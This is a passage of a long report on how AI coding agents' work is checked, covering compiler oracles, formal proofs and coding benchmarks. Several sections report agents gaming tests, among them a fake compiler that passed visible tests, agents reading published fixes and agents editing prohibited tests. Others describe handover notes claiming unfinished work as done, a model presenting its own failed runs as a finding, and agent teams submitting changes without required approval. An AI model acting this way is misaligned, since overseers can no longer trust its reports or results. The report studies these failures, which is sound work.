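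A test suite with hundreds of separate failures is easy to share among 16 agents. The Linux kernel was harder to divide because it either worked or didn't, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, as an oracle. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files were not the problem. If it failed, the test could switch some of them back to GCC and try again. If one file in a thousand is at fault, halving the number of possible files each time finds it in about ten rounds. Each agent could now work on a different bug in a different file. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were both compiled with the agents' compiler, and finding these required a further search for pairs.

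Besides showing whether the kernel worked, GCC made it possible to split a single failure with thousands of possible causes into many small failures, each with a known location. This requires a correct version of every part, which rarely exists for new software.

The project did not produce a full replacement for GCC. To start Linux on ordinary PC processors, a compiler has to produce 16-bit code that fits in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for this step. Its own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable. The programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

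The tests could catch that damage but not prevent it, which suggests that by then the limit was the model or the code's design, not the verifier. Carlini's trials of earlier models on the same task support this. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. According to Willison (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, was generally impressed when he reviewed the finished code, and he expects design and stewardship to matter more as AI automates implementation. C compilers are also a favourable case for validation, because programmers have spent decades writing tests for them and several good ones already exist for comparison.

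### Machine-checked proof

A formal proof can cover every possible input to a program, while even an excellent test suite tries only some of them. Someone first writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do. The proof then derives that statement from a mathematical model of how the program runs, and a proof checker accepts the proof only if every logical step is valid.

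Until recently, formal verification took so much expert work that hardly anyone did it. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof per line of code.

Proof checkers suit language models very well. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the agent will have to try again. In the selection formula, b is practically zero, so an accepted proof is valid however rarely the model succeeds. One good attempt in a thousand is enough if the user can pay for a thousand attempts. The checker also gives good feedback by showing where the argument fails, and the agent can prove a long result in small pieces.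 Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely by itself for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, with 29,500 intermediate results and 13 million lines in the proof language Lean.

The same approach now works on ordinary software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started from existing fuzz tests, each of which passes inputs to a library through a small program called an entry point. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for 239 entry points, Claude proved that the program will exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes.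 The work took a few weeks, and Claude also patched bugs it found along the way. It couldn't find proofs for some other entry points.

Comparing a few weeks with seL4's 20 person-years exaggerates the progress, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification describes, while these proofs show only that the programs don't fail in certain ways. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy the property. The project used the easiest oracle to obtain, the absence of a crash, and checked it for every input within the limit rather than only those a fuzzer happens to try. That is very useful for security, but it doesn't supply the right answers that other tests lack. Even so, no team of human experts could have done this for 123 libraries in a few weeks.

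A proof also covers only the model of the program. Anthropic and Theorem modelled each compiled program rather than its source code, so a compiler error can't invalidate the result. But they modelled each program as running in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on Linux and a RISC-V processor, so the proofs don't cover a fault that appears only when two threads use the library at once.

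Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that, as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is now deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in this being difficult, but their main example is persuasive. The head of Claude Code had Claude Opus 5.5 translate part of Claude Code's software into formal models, and got 16 proposed fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and call such an exercise an excellent way to find bugs, but they argue that it doesn't establish that the code is correct, because a proof checks the code only against the model and specification that somebody chose. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also optimistic about formal verification, but notes that formally verified systems still have bugs and that people mean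 very different things by the term.

This problem mostly doesn't affect Fermat's theorem, because its statement fits on one line and mathematicians have agreed on what it means for centuries, but it does affect the shop's address book. Someone might reasonably specify that every order must refer to an address in the customer's current list. An agent could then write a program that, whenever a customer deletes an address, changes all the old orders that used it to the customer's default address. The program would meet the specification for every possible input, and a proof checker would accept a proof of that, but the shop would lose its record of where it had sent those orders.

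## When passing the tests does not mean the work is done

A verifier can accept bad work in two ways. Its tests may be too weak, as when an agent makes an honest attempt at the online shop's address change but old orders lose their addresses, and no test checks for this. Or the agent may be reward hacking, making the tests pass even though customers still can't save a second address.

The engineer sees the same passing result whether the agent made an honest mistake or worked towards the verifier's approval, but better tests affect the two problems differently. Honest mistakes don't depend on what the tests cover, so each new test has some chance of catching one. An agent that works towards the verifier's approval will tend to find whatever gaps remain in the tests, and more attempts give it more chances to do so.

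### Changes that maintainers would reject

Open-source projects have maintainers, who review each proposed change (a "pull request" or PR) and decide whether to merge it into the main code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes what four maintainers from scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest thought of agents' work on SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or an agent had written each one. The benchmark's tests had been passed by 265 of these changes.

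METR concludes that the maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written changes that pass the tests. This figure is adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers. When METR gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, which turns 34% into 50%. Without the adjustment, the agents' acceptance rates were a third to a half of their test scores.

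The adjustment is rough. It uses only 47 human changes, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, and a raw 34% could become between 42% and 62% after adjustment. Human programmers can also usually revise a change after a reviewer comments on it, whereas the agents had one attempt.

For each rejection, the maintainers chose one of three main reasons: poor code quality (such as wordy code or code that ignores the project's conventions), damage to other code, or failure to fix the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't fix the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, an area where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models. METR thinks that better prompting could probably resolve many of the quality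 problems, so the study doesn't show that agents are incapable of writing acceptable changes.

These changes were also small, with human solutions averaging about 17 lines. An earlier METR comparison used 18 larger tasks, with human solutions averaging over 500 lines. Instead of relying on the tests, METR staff reviewed one model's work as a whole, which METR calls holistic scoring. METR reports that performance dropped substantially there too.

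It isn't clear whether the gap grows as models improve. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test scores, by about 10 percentage points a year, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Among models that were the best of their time, the difference was only 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

### Tests written for one particular solution

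The maintainers also looked at 31 changes from 27 tasks that had failed the tests. They found a valid change for only one of those tasks. On this evidence, SWE-bench Verified's tests pass bad work far more often than they fail good work.

Audits by OpenAI seem to conflict with METR's finding. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of that benchmark. But OpenAI counted faulty tasks, which may still grade most attempts correctly, while METR counted good changes that the tests had rejected.

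Both kinds of error arise because most of these tests come from the pull request that originally fixed the bug. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write such tests to check a specific change, not to define a standard that any correct solution would meet. A test may therefore require a detail of the original fix, as the pylint test did with a function's name, and fail to catch mistakes that the original programmer didn't make.

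Instead of inherited tests, DeepSWE uses a handwritten verifier for each task, which according to Epoch AI checks what the program does, not how the agent wrote it. This should accept a wider range of correct solutions, but because the verifier checks only behaviour, it can't detect whether working code will be hard to maintain.

### Grading as a maintainer would

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to test whether a maintainer would merge an agent's change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 projects. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

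Every task has a list of weighted criteria. Some are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse a change that failed them. If a change fails any blocker, it scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Some criteria limit which files the agent may touch or how many lines it may add. Others require the agent's own tests to fail on the original code, because a test that passes before the repair can't be detecting the bug.

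In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a C++ program through a single new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the function and printed the others directly. The output is the same, so a test of behaviour would pass, but this counts as a blocker in the task. If a programmer later changed the function to save warnings in a file, the file would get only the first line of each multi-line warning.

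Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) presents a harder version of its benchmark, with 43% more blocking criteria. The new version puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning requirements that an agent should be able to infer from the request and the code. For example, if the request describes a bug in one place and similar code elsewhere has the same bug, the agent should fix it in both places. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 43.9% to 19.3%. The stricter criteria may not be the main cause of the lower scores, because the reference solutions also change 89% more lines on average.

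In the newest results, from November 2026, Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. The comparison isn't quite even, since Fable 5.2 ran at extra-high reasoning effort and Carbon at medium. At its maximum effort setting, Fable 5.2 scored lower than at extra-high and cost an average of $44.70 per task.

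Changes that clear every blocker still lose points for lesser faults, so a score of 49.1% means that a maintainer would merge at least 49.1% of the changes. If the acceptable changes met 80% of the weighted criteria on average, for instance, a maintainer would merge about 61%.

Senior SWE-Bench reports the two standards separately. According to *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026), Claude Opus 5 passed the behaviour tests on 62.1% of tasks. Its "tasteful" solve rate, which also accounts for bloated code and the project's usual practices, was 34.7%. So about 44% of its working solutions fell short on quality, not far from METR's finding with much older models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same tasteful rate. Each of the three models met this standard on 33 tasks, but only 13 of those tasks were common to all three.

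### Testing the graders with bad work

ExpertCrowd-SWE, from the freelance platform Toptal, tests its graders before it tests agents. Its 100 tasks come from engineers who know the codebases well. The typical request is 148 words long, and the typical reference solution changes 471 lines. Each grader must give full marks to the reference solution, and zero both to the untouched code and to a change that adds only comments. For 42 tasks, the grader must also give a low score to a deliberately lazy change, and for 30 tasks it must reject a change designed to cheat. For 35 tasks, it must pass a different valid solution, which checks that it isn't too strict.

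Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task. These are the results for five of them.

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
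| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 typically did most of what the request asked, but it did everything in only about a quarter of its runs. It got full credit at least once on more tasks than GPT-6 Astra did, so an engineer who can check several attempts might prefer it, while someone who will use the first attempt might prefer GPT-6 Astra for its greater consistency.

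The 3.6-point difference between their average scores could be due to chance. It also depends on how Vrdoljak and colleagues treated runs that reached a limit on steps or output. They excluded and repeated these runs, 27 by Claude Opus 5.5 and none by GPT-6 Astra. If those 27 had counted as zeros, Opus 5.5's score would have been about 64%, level with GPT-6 Astra's, although some of the unfinished work might have earned partial credit.

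Like FrontierCode, the benchmark has blockers, but failing one only caps the score, for example at 60%. Fourteen tasks also have "gates", requirements such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, and failing one reduces the score to zero. These rules lowered the scores of about one run in ten. Without them, Claude Opus 5.5's average would have been only 3.7 points higher, so most of the points it lost were for incomplete or incorrect work, not for otherwise good changes that a maintainer would reject.

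The rates of full credit are low partly because Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks to be difficult for current models. On DeepSWE, four models in the table (all except Claude Fable 5.1) score between 71.4% and 72.3%. On Vrdoljak and colleagues' tasks, the same four models' scores span 34.8 points. Partial credit and different tasks probably both contribute to the wider spread, but no experiment has yet separated their effects.

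### Visible tests and larger programs

Some agents tried shortcuts on SWE-Marathon and read the published fixes on SWE-bench Pro. Such behaviour can inflate a benchmark score unless someone looks for it. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to find the runs that its reviewers should examine. The runs for one model should take about a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because of these checks and partly because of technical faults.

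Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tried to measure how much visible test results overstate the quality of agents' programs. Their 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, which reads a common data format and takes about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent can run tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests then check combinations of the same features, and the specification requires both to work. Zhao and colleagues define

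reward hacking gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

All the models came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but many programs did much worse on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues report that the average gap between the two scores grew with the size of the reference program. They also fitted a line to the 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, and found that it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, or about 8 points for each doubling.

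Size accounts for only 21% of the variation, however, so it is a poor predictor for any single program. Some small programs had features that were hard to combine, and some large ones divided easily into parts.

The name "reward hacking gap" is also misleading, because Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits when they examined the programs. More often, agents built each feature separately and never made the features work together. One database program could join tables, group rows or filter groups correctly when a query did only one of these. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for one feature couldn't use the results of another. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate reward hacking, and by the definition used here it is mostly a case of weak tests.

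Some gap would appear even without gaming, because the hidden tests are harder. Suppose each feature works 95% of the time, independently of the others, and each visible test needs one feature while each hidden test needs four. The program would pass 95% of the visible tests and 0.95^4, or about 81%, of the hidden ones.

The deliberate exploits are rare but can be extreme. In one run, an agent wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, and later a fake one that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it kept the fake. Selection makes a fault in the verifier worse when bad work can score higher than good work, as it does when choosing among finished attempts.

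Zhao and colleagues argue that the gap grows with program size because the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of tests for single features. A program with 10 features has 45 possible pairs, while one with 100 has 4,950. But their test suites hardly grew. The smallest group of programs averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, and the largest averaged 54 for 45,600, so each test had to cover nearly nine times as much code in the larger programs. Some of the growth in the gap may come from keeping the number of tests nearly constant, and a real project that added tests as it grew might do better.

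Stronger models had smaller gaps, which suggests that some of the problem will shrink as models improve. The study's main agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, both now several releases old. But even the strongest models had a gap, and letting agents search for longer didn't reliably close it.

### What stricter grading can and cannot fix

One reply is that all this comes from bad tests, and that developers can solve it by writing stricter ones and hiding some of them from the agent. Some evidence supports this. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests for combinations of features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 percentage points to 9. Lu and colleagues report that the rate of wrongly accepted solutions is 81% lower on FrontierCode than on SWE-bench Pro, although this figure comes from FrontierCode's own makers.

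But the extra visible tests had mixed results. The gap on the C compiler task grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Zhao and colleagues think richer tests help an agent that is capable of the work but lacks information about what is wrong. If the agent can't make the features work together, more tests won't give it that ability. They can still protect the customer from a bad program, even if they don't help the agent finish a harder one.

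Strict graders also take a long time to build. At 40 hours per task, FrontierCode's original 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. That is reasonable for a benchmark that will test many models, but much less so for an engineer who wants to delegate one 12-hour task and would need longer than that to write its grader. Some checks can be reused, such as limits on which files an agent may change, but the criteria for whether old orders keep their addresses apply only to this feature.

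Code quality is particularly hard to judge automatically. FrontierCode and Senior SWE-Bench use AI models to judge some aspects of it. Senior SWE-Bench averages the scores of two judges, which gives more consistent results than using one. Vrdoljak and colleagues worried about the bias and reliability of AI judges and gave them less than 1% of the total weight, so the resulting scores are more repeatable but depend much less on whether the code is well designed. Human judgement isn't perfectly consistent either. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the changes that their own projects had merged.

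A very strict grader can also understate how useful an agent is. A reviewer would need only one comment to point out the multi-line warning that failed FrontierCode's blocker, and the agent could probably fix it in minutes. A zero is a fair score if the agent's first version goes straight into the product, but not if an engineer will review it.

Hidden tests work best the first time they are used. If the shop's engineer runs them and finds that old orders have lost their addresses, the engineer can give the agent the failing test, and the agent can repair the fault. But the agent has now seen that test, so the engineer needs new hidden tests to check whether the repaired version works in cases the old one doesn't cover.

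## Whether the gains carry over to engineering outside benchmarks

Maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests, so a score can overstate an agent's usefulness even on the benchmark's own tasks. The forecast's fourth premise, that gains on benchmarks hold in real work, has to survive more than this, because real work can differ from a benchmark in at least four ways:

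- The model has never seen the code or its solution.
- The code belongs to a company with its own rules, which no public source describes.
- Nobody has written down all the requirements, so the agent has to collect them from people.
- A test takes days, or needs a physical object.

The premise is that gains on benchmarks carry over to other engineering work, and this can be true even if agents score lower on that work. An agent that scores 70% on a benchmark and 30% on a company's own tasks still supports the premise if both scores have doubled in a year.

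### Code the model has not seen

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified partly because of contamination, which is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. Contamination inflates scores. It can also distort the trend across models, which matters more for the forecast. Copies and discussions of a public fix accumulate over the years, so a newer model has had more chances to see it than an older one, and some of the apparent improvement in engineering may come from recall.

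A model's memory of its training data can also help without supplying the fix. A model trained on the code of Django, a popular Python framework for websites, will probably look in the right place for a new bug in it. This is useful to the many companies that build on Django, but it helps little with code that only one company has seen.

Memorisation is probably not the main source of the gains, since models also rebuilt MirrorCode programs they showed no sign of having memorised. Four recent models each solve just over 70% of DeepSWE. Its creators describe the tasks as original, though the models may have been trained on the surrounding projects.

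### Private code and company rules

The Real-SWE benchmark removes most of that familiarity. Its ten tasks come from production code licensed from companies, and neither the code nor the solutions are on the public internet.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) gives the instructions for one task, in which a billing service issues every invoice without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need an outside tax service to calculate the tax on each invoice from the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers pay no tax in any of these cases. If the tax service rejects an address, the program must report the problem and still issue the invoice. After the invoice is settled, the program must file the sale with the tax service.

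Each rule would be easy to program on its own, but the rules interact. The agent also has to work out from the code how this company records exemptions and which accounts use the tax service's test server. The tests may require only behaviour that the instructions state or that an agent could reasonably discover.

Eight combinations of model and harness attempted each task eight times.

| Model | Harness | Successful runs out of 80 | Rate |
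|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 31 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 27 | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 25 | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 23 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 19 | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 19 | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 15 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 13 | 16.2% |

Ten tasks are a very small sample of company work. The 95% interval for Fable 5.1's success rate would be about ±11 percentage points if its 80 runs were independent. It would be about ±30 points if the model either always succeeded or always failed on each task, because the effective sample size would then be ten. The true margin is somewhere in between, so the order of the leading models is weak evidence of which is better. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit almost three times as often as Fable 5.1.

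GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash both solve about 72% of DeepSWE, more than twice their rates on Specific Labs' tasks. Vague instructions probably don't explain the drop, since Specific Labs considers its instructions about as specific as DeepSWE's. The models may do worse because the code is unfamiliar, or the tasks may be harder, since many involve several services at once. Separating these explanations would require comparing public and private tasks of similar size and type.

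The comparison between OpenAI's two models is more encouraging. In the same harness, the success rate rose from 16.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 33.8% for GPT-6 Astra. With only ten tasks, some of that increase could be luck, but it is what we would expect if improvements carry over to private code but success rates there stay much lower than on public benchmarks.

A company's product may also be spread over several repositories, as the online shop might be if its server and phone app each had one. If the agent changes the server to send a list of addresses while the app still expects a single address, both can pass their own tests and the shop will still be broken. *CrossSWE* (Sun, 2026) tests models on 171 real changes that span repositories, taken from 165 public repositories, after checking that changing only some of the repositories involved would not be enough. The best of five models, GPT-6.1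 Sol, succeeded 58.5% of the time. Inconsistency between repositories was the most common type of failure, at 44.2%.

Nearly correct work is also rarely good enough for business software. The payments company Stripe tested agents on real payment integrations in November 2026. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports an average score of 78.1%, but only 29.4% of the runs passed every required check.

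### Requirements that only colleagues know

Someone has already written the instructions for all these tasks. An engineer who is asked to let a shop's customers save several addresses might first have to learn from the warehouse that couriers need a phone number for each address, and from the legal department how long the shop may keep an address after a customer deletes it.

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests this part of the job with 101 assignments in 101 real repositories. Each agent joins a simulated company with 26 colleagues, who differ in their responsibilities, knowledge and willingness to help. The agent starts with a brief handoff note and has to find the requirements, resolve contradictions between them, and write code that passes hidden tests.

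According to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), the handoff note for an assignment averages just over 200 words, while the reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files. The agent has eight hours to complete the assignment, and the requirements are spread over six colleagues on average, as well as documents, chats and old code changes.

| Model | Target tests passed | Assignments completed |
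|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, typically sent its colleagues no messages and learned only about 2% of the requirements they held.

Agents may also fail because they don't know what the customer wants. That would count against the forecast's second premise, because better reasoning, longer context and better tests don't supply this knowledge. Xuan's team measured the effect of this missing knowledge by giving GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start. The share of target tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points for both models, but neither completed more assignments.

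Giving GPT-6 Astra the full requirements eliminated about 43% of its failing tests (16 of the 37 percentage points it had been missing). Missing information therefore caused a large part of the failures, but probably less than half. Cornelißen reports a similar result from the record of Claude Opus 5.5's runs. Of the failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement, 56% failed even though the agent had that requirement.

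Asking colleagues may still matter even though completions didn't change, because an assignment counts as complete only if every test passes. With 20 independent tests, an agent that passes 63% of them would almost never complete an assignment, and one that passes 79% would do so about once in a hundred attempts. The few assignments completed would be the easy ones. The completion rate is also imprecise, since eight successes out of 101 gives a 95% interval of about 4% to 15%.

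On average, Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions about an item on the project board to the colleague responsible for it, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason was that in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never returned to the question. This might be a failure of memory that a simple list of open questions would fix, but the study didn't test this.

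Its handover notes were also unreliable, as 255 of the 826 requirements it reported as finished failed their tests. In 15 of 94 assignments that explicitly prohibited changes to existing tests, agents changed or deleted test code.

### How far simulated colleagues can be trusted

*TheAgentCompany* (2024) already let agents message colleagues played by language models in a chat program. In SWE-CoWork, GPT-5.6 Terra plays the colleagues, and it is an open question whether it behaves enough like people in an office. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a similar test, acknowledges that its simulated coworkers may be more cooperative or more patient than people. If so, real colleagues would make the work harder. But a real colleague might also notice that an agent had misunderstood the assignment and say so without being asked.

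Another simulation suggests that the best models can handle a good deal of coordination. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 nine-hour workdays, each with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 colleagues. The agent has routine duties and runs a project with some subtasks that only its colleagues can complete, while new events keep changing its priorities. A day counts as solved if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

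A model that can get through most of ORGWorld's days can presumably remember to ask a question a second time when it needs to. This makes it more likely that the size of the programming work, as well as the need to consult people, keeps SWE-CoWork's completion rate so low. The comparison is limited because ORGWorld doesn't test engineering and its leading model is newer than the leading models in SWE-CoWork.

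*SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) makes tasks harder by dividing authority as well as information among four or five agents. Each agent acts for a different person, such as the programmer, a reviewer, the owner of the affected code or the person in charge of testing. Only the programmer's agent can edit the code, and only the tester's agent can submit the change. The best team of recent models fixed 35.2% of the 250 bugs. Depending on the model, 63% to 81% of the runs that completed every required approval and test still submitted a patch that failed the official evaluation.

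The 35.2% can't be compared with scores on SWE-bench Verified. The bugs come from the original SWE-bench and a subset of it, and OpenAI's reviewers had rejected most of the original tasks they examined. The agents also see only a cut-down version of each project, typically four files and 116 lines, so they can't search the rest of the code.

In some runs, the agents who had to approve a change couldn't read the evidence they needed. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 waited for approval until they ran out of turns, while teams of GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V3.2 usually submitted the change without approval. A sensible employee would report the problem to someone who could fix it.

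### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

An organisation can avoid simulated colleagues by giving agents its own work and judging the results as it would an employee's. Epoch AI began doing this in February 2026, when one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to automate three of his tasks.

One was a software project described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), in which Claude Code tried to rebuild the web interface for an economic model with over forty parameters. The agent had the research paper and the original web page, and it produced a working site. But many of the site's predictions differed greatly from the original's, and a feature for comparing settings was missing. The agent could have checked its numbers against the original page, so evidently agents don't always use a good standard when they have one. Ho thought the project would take someone familiar with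 the paper several days, and gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2027.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the organisation then expanded the experiment, giving six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Each score is the percentage of items that the model's output met on a checklist for human work, and 100% means Epoch AI would be happy to automate the task. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

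*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that meeting 65% of the items doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met the easier ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Its code worked, but its conclusion would have misled anyone who relied on it.

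The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making exercise from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that task.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round, which tested newer models. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

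METR's time horizons likewise measure agents against people who are new to a project. This is a lower standard than measuring them against Epoch AI's employees, who know what Epoch's readers expect and which mistakes the organisation has made before.

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. An agent with that preference would be a poor reviewer of its own code in cases where tests can't determine whether the code is good.

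One small research organisation, Epoch AI, ran this trial, and its own staff set and graded the tasks. Most of the tasks aren't engineering, and a different employer might accept work that Epoch AI would reject. But the trial is one of the few tests in which the people who would use the output decide whether it is good enough.

### Slow tests and physical products

In software, a test often takes seconds or minutes, so an agent can make many attempts. GPT-5.5, for example, made 224 submissions on the gravitational-wave task in EdgeBench. If each had required a day in a laboratory, one after another, they would have taken more than seven months. Slow tests would make an agent rely more on planning and less on trial and error, so skill at fixing code from test results might help much less.

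Engineers use simulations to avoid some of the wait. An agent designing a metal bracket could run hundreds of simulated load tests overnight. But a simulation, like a formal proof, covers only what its model includes. A bracket might hold the weight in simulation but crack in use because the factory used a different alloy or the machine vibrates.

There is little evidence yet on how well agents do real engineering work. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, including 3D and computer-aided design, architecture, video and web applications. Human evaluators compare each result with a professional's work and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 produced acceptable work on 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.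 The best agent at the benchmark's release scored 2.5%.

The newer models also used better harnesses, so the models alone may not account for the whole increase. The figure combines many fields, so an agent could raise it by improving at web applications without improving at CAD. Even on the CAD projects, the evaluators judge a digital file, not a manufactured part. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews this benchmark and two others, and concludes that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could do whole jobs.

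GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks across 11 fields, including chip design, hardware design and materials science. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. A model's overall rank is therefore a poor guide to its performance in a particular kind of engineering.

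Ability doesn't carry over evenly even between mathematics and software, two fields where results are comparatively easy to check. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a capabilities index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of this index but scored 164 on the software version, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. The difference in ranking suggests that better reasoning isn't a single ability that helps equally everywhere.

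The forecast for chips, machines and buildings is therefore mostly an extrapolation from software. The Remote Labor Index shows that agents are improving at mixed work that includes some design, but none of these results shows an agent completing a long project that depends on physical tests.

### What AI companies report about their own use

Companies that build these models also use them heavily, and their figures sound much more impressive than an 8% completion rate. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) reports, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic's engineers were each contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

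Both figures measure the volume of code. An agent that renames a hundred functions can produce more lines than one that finds a subtle fault in a payment system. If useful work had grown in proportion to code, an engineer would now do in a week what took 45 weeks in 2024. Agents also tend to write longer code than necessary, as in SlopCodeBench, though Anthropic's own code may be better.

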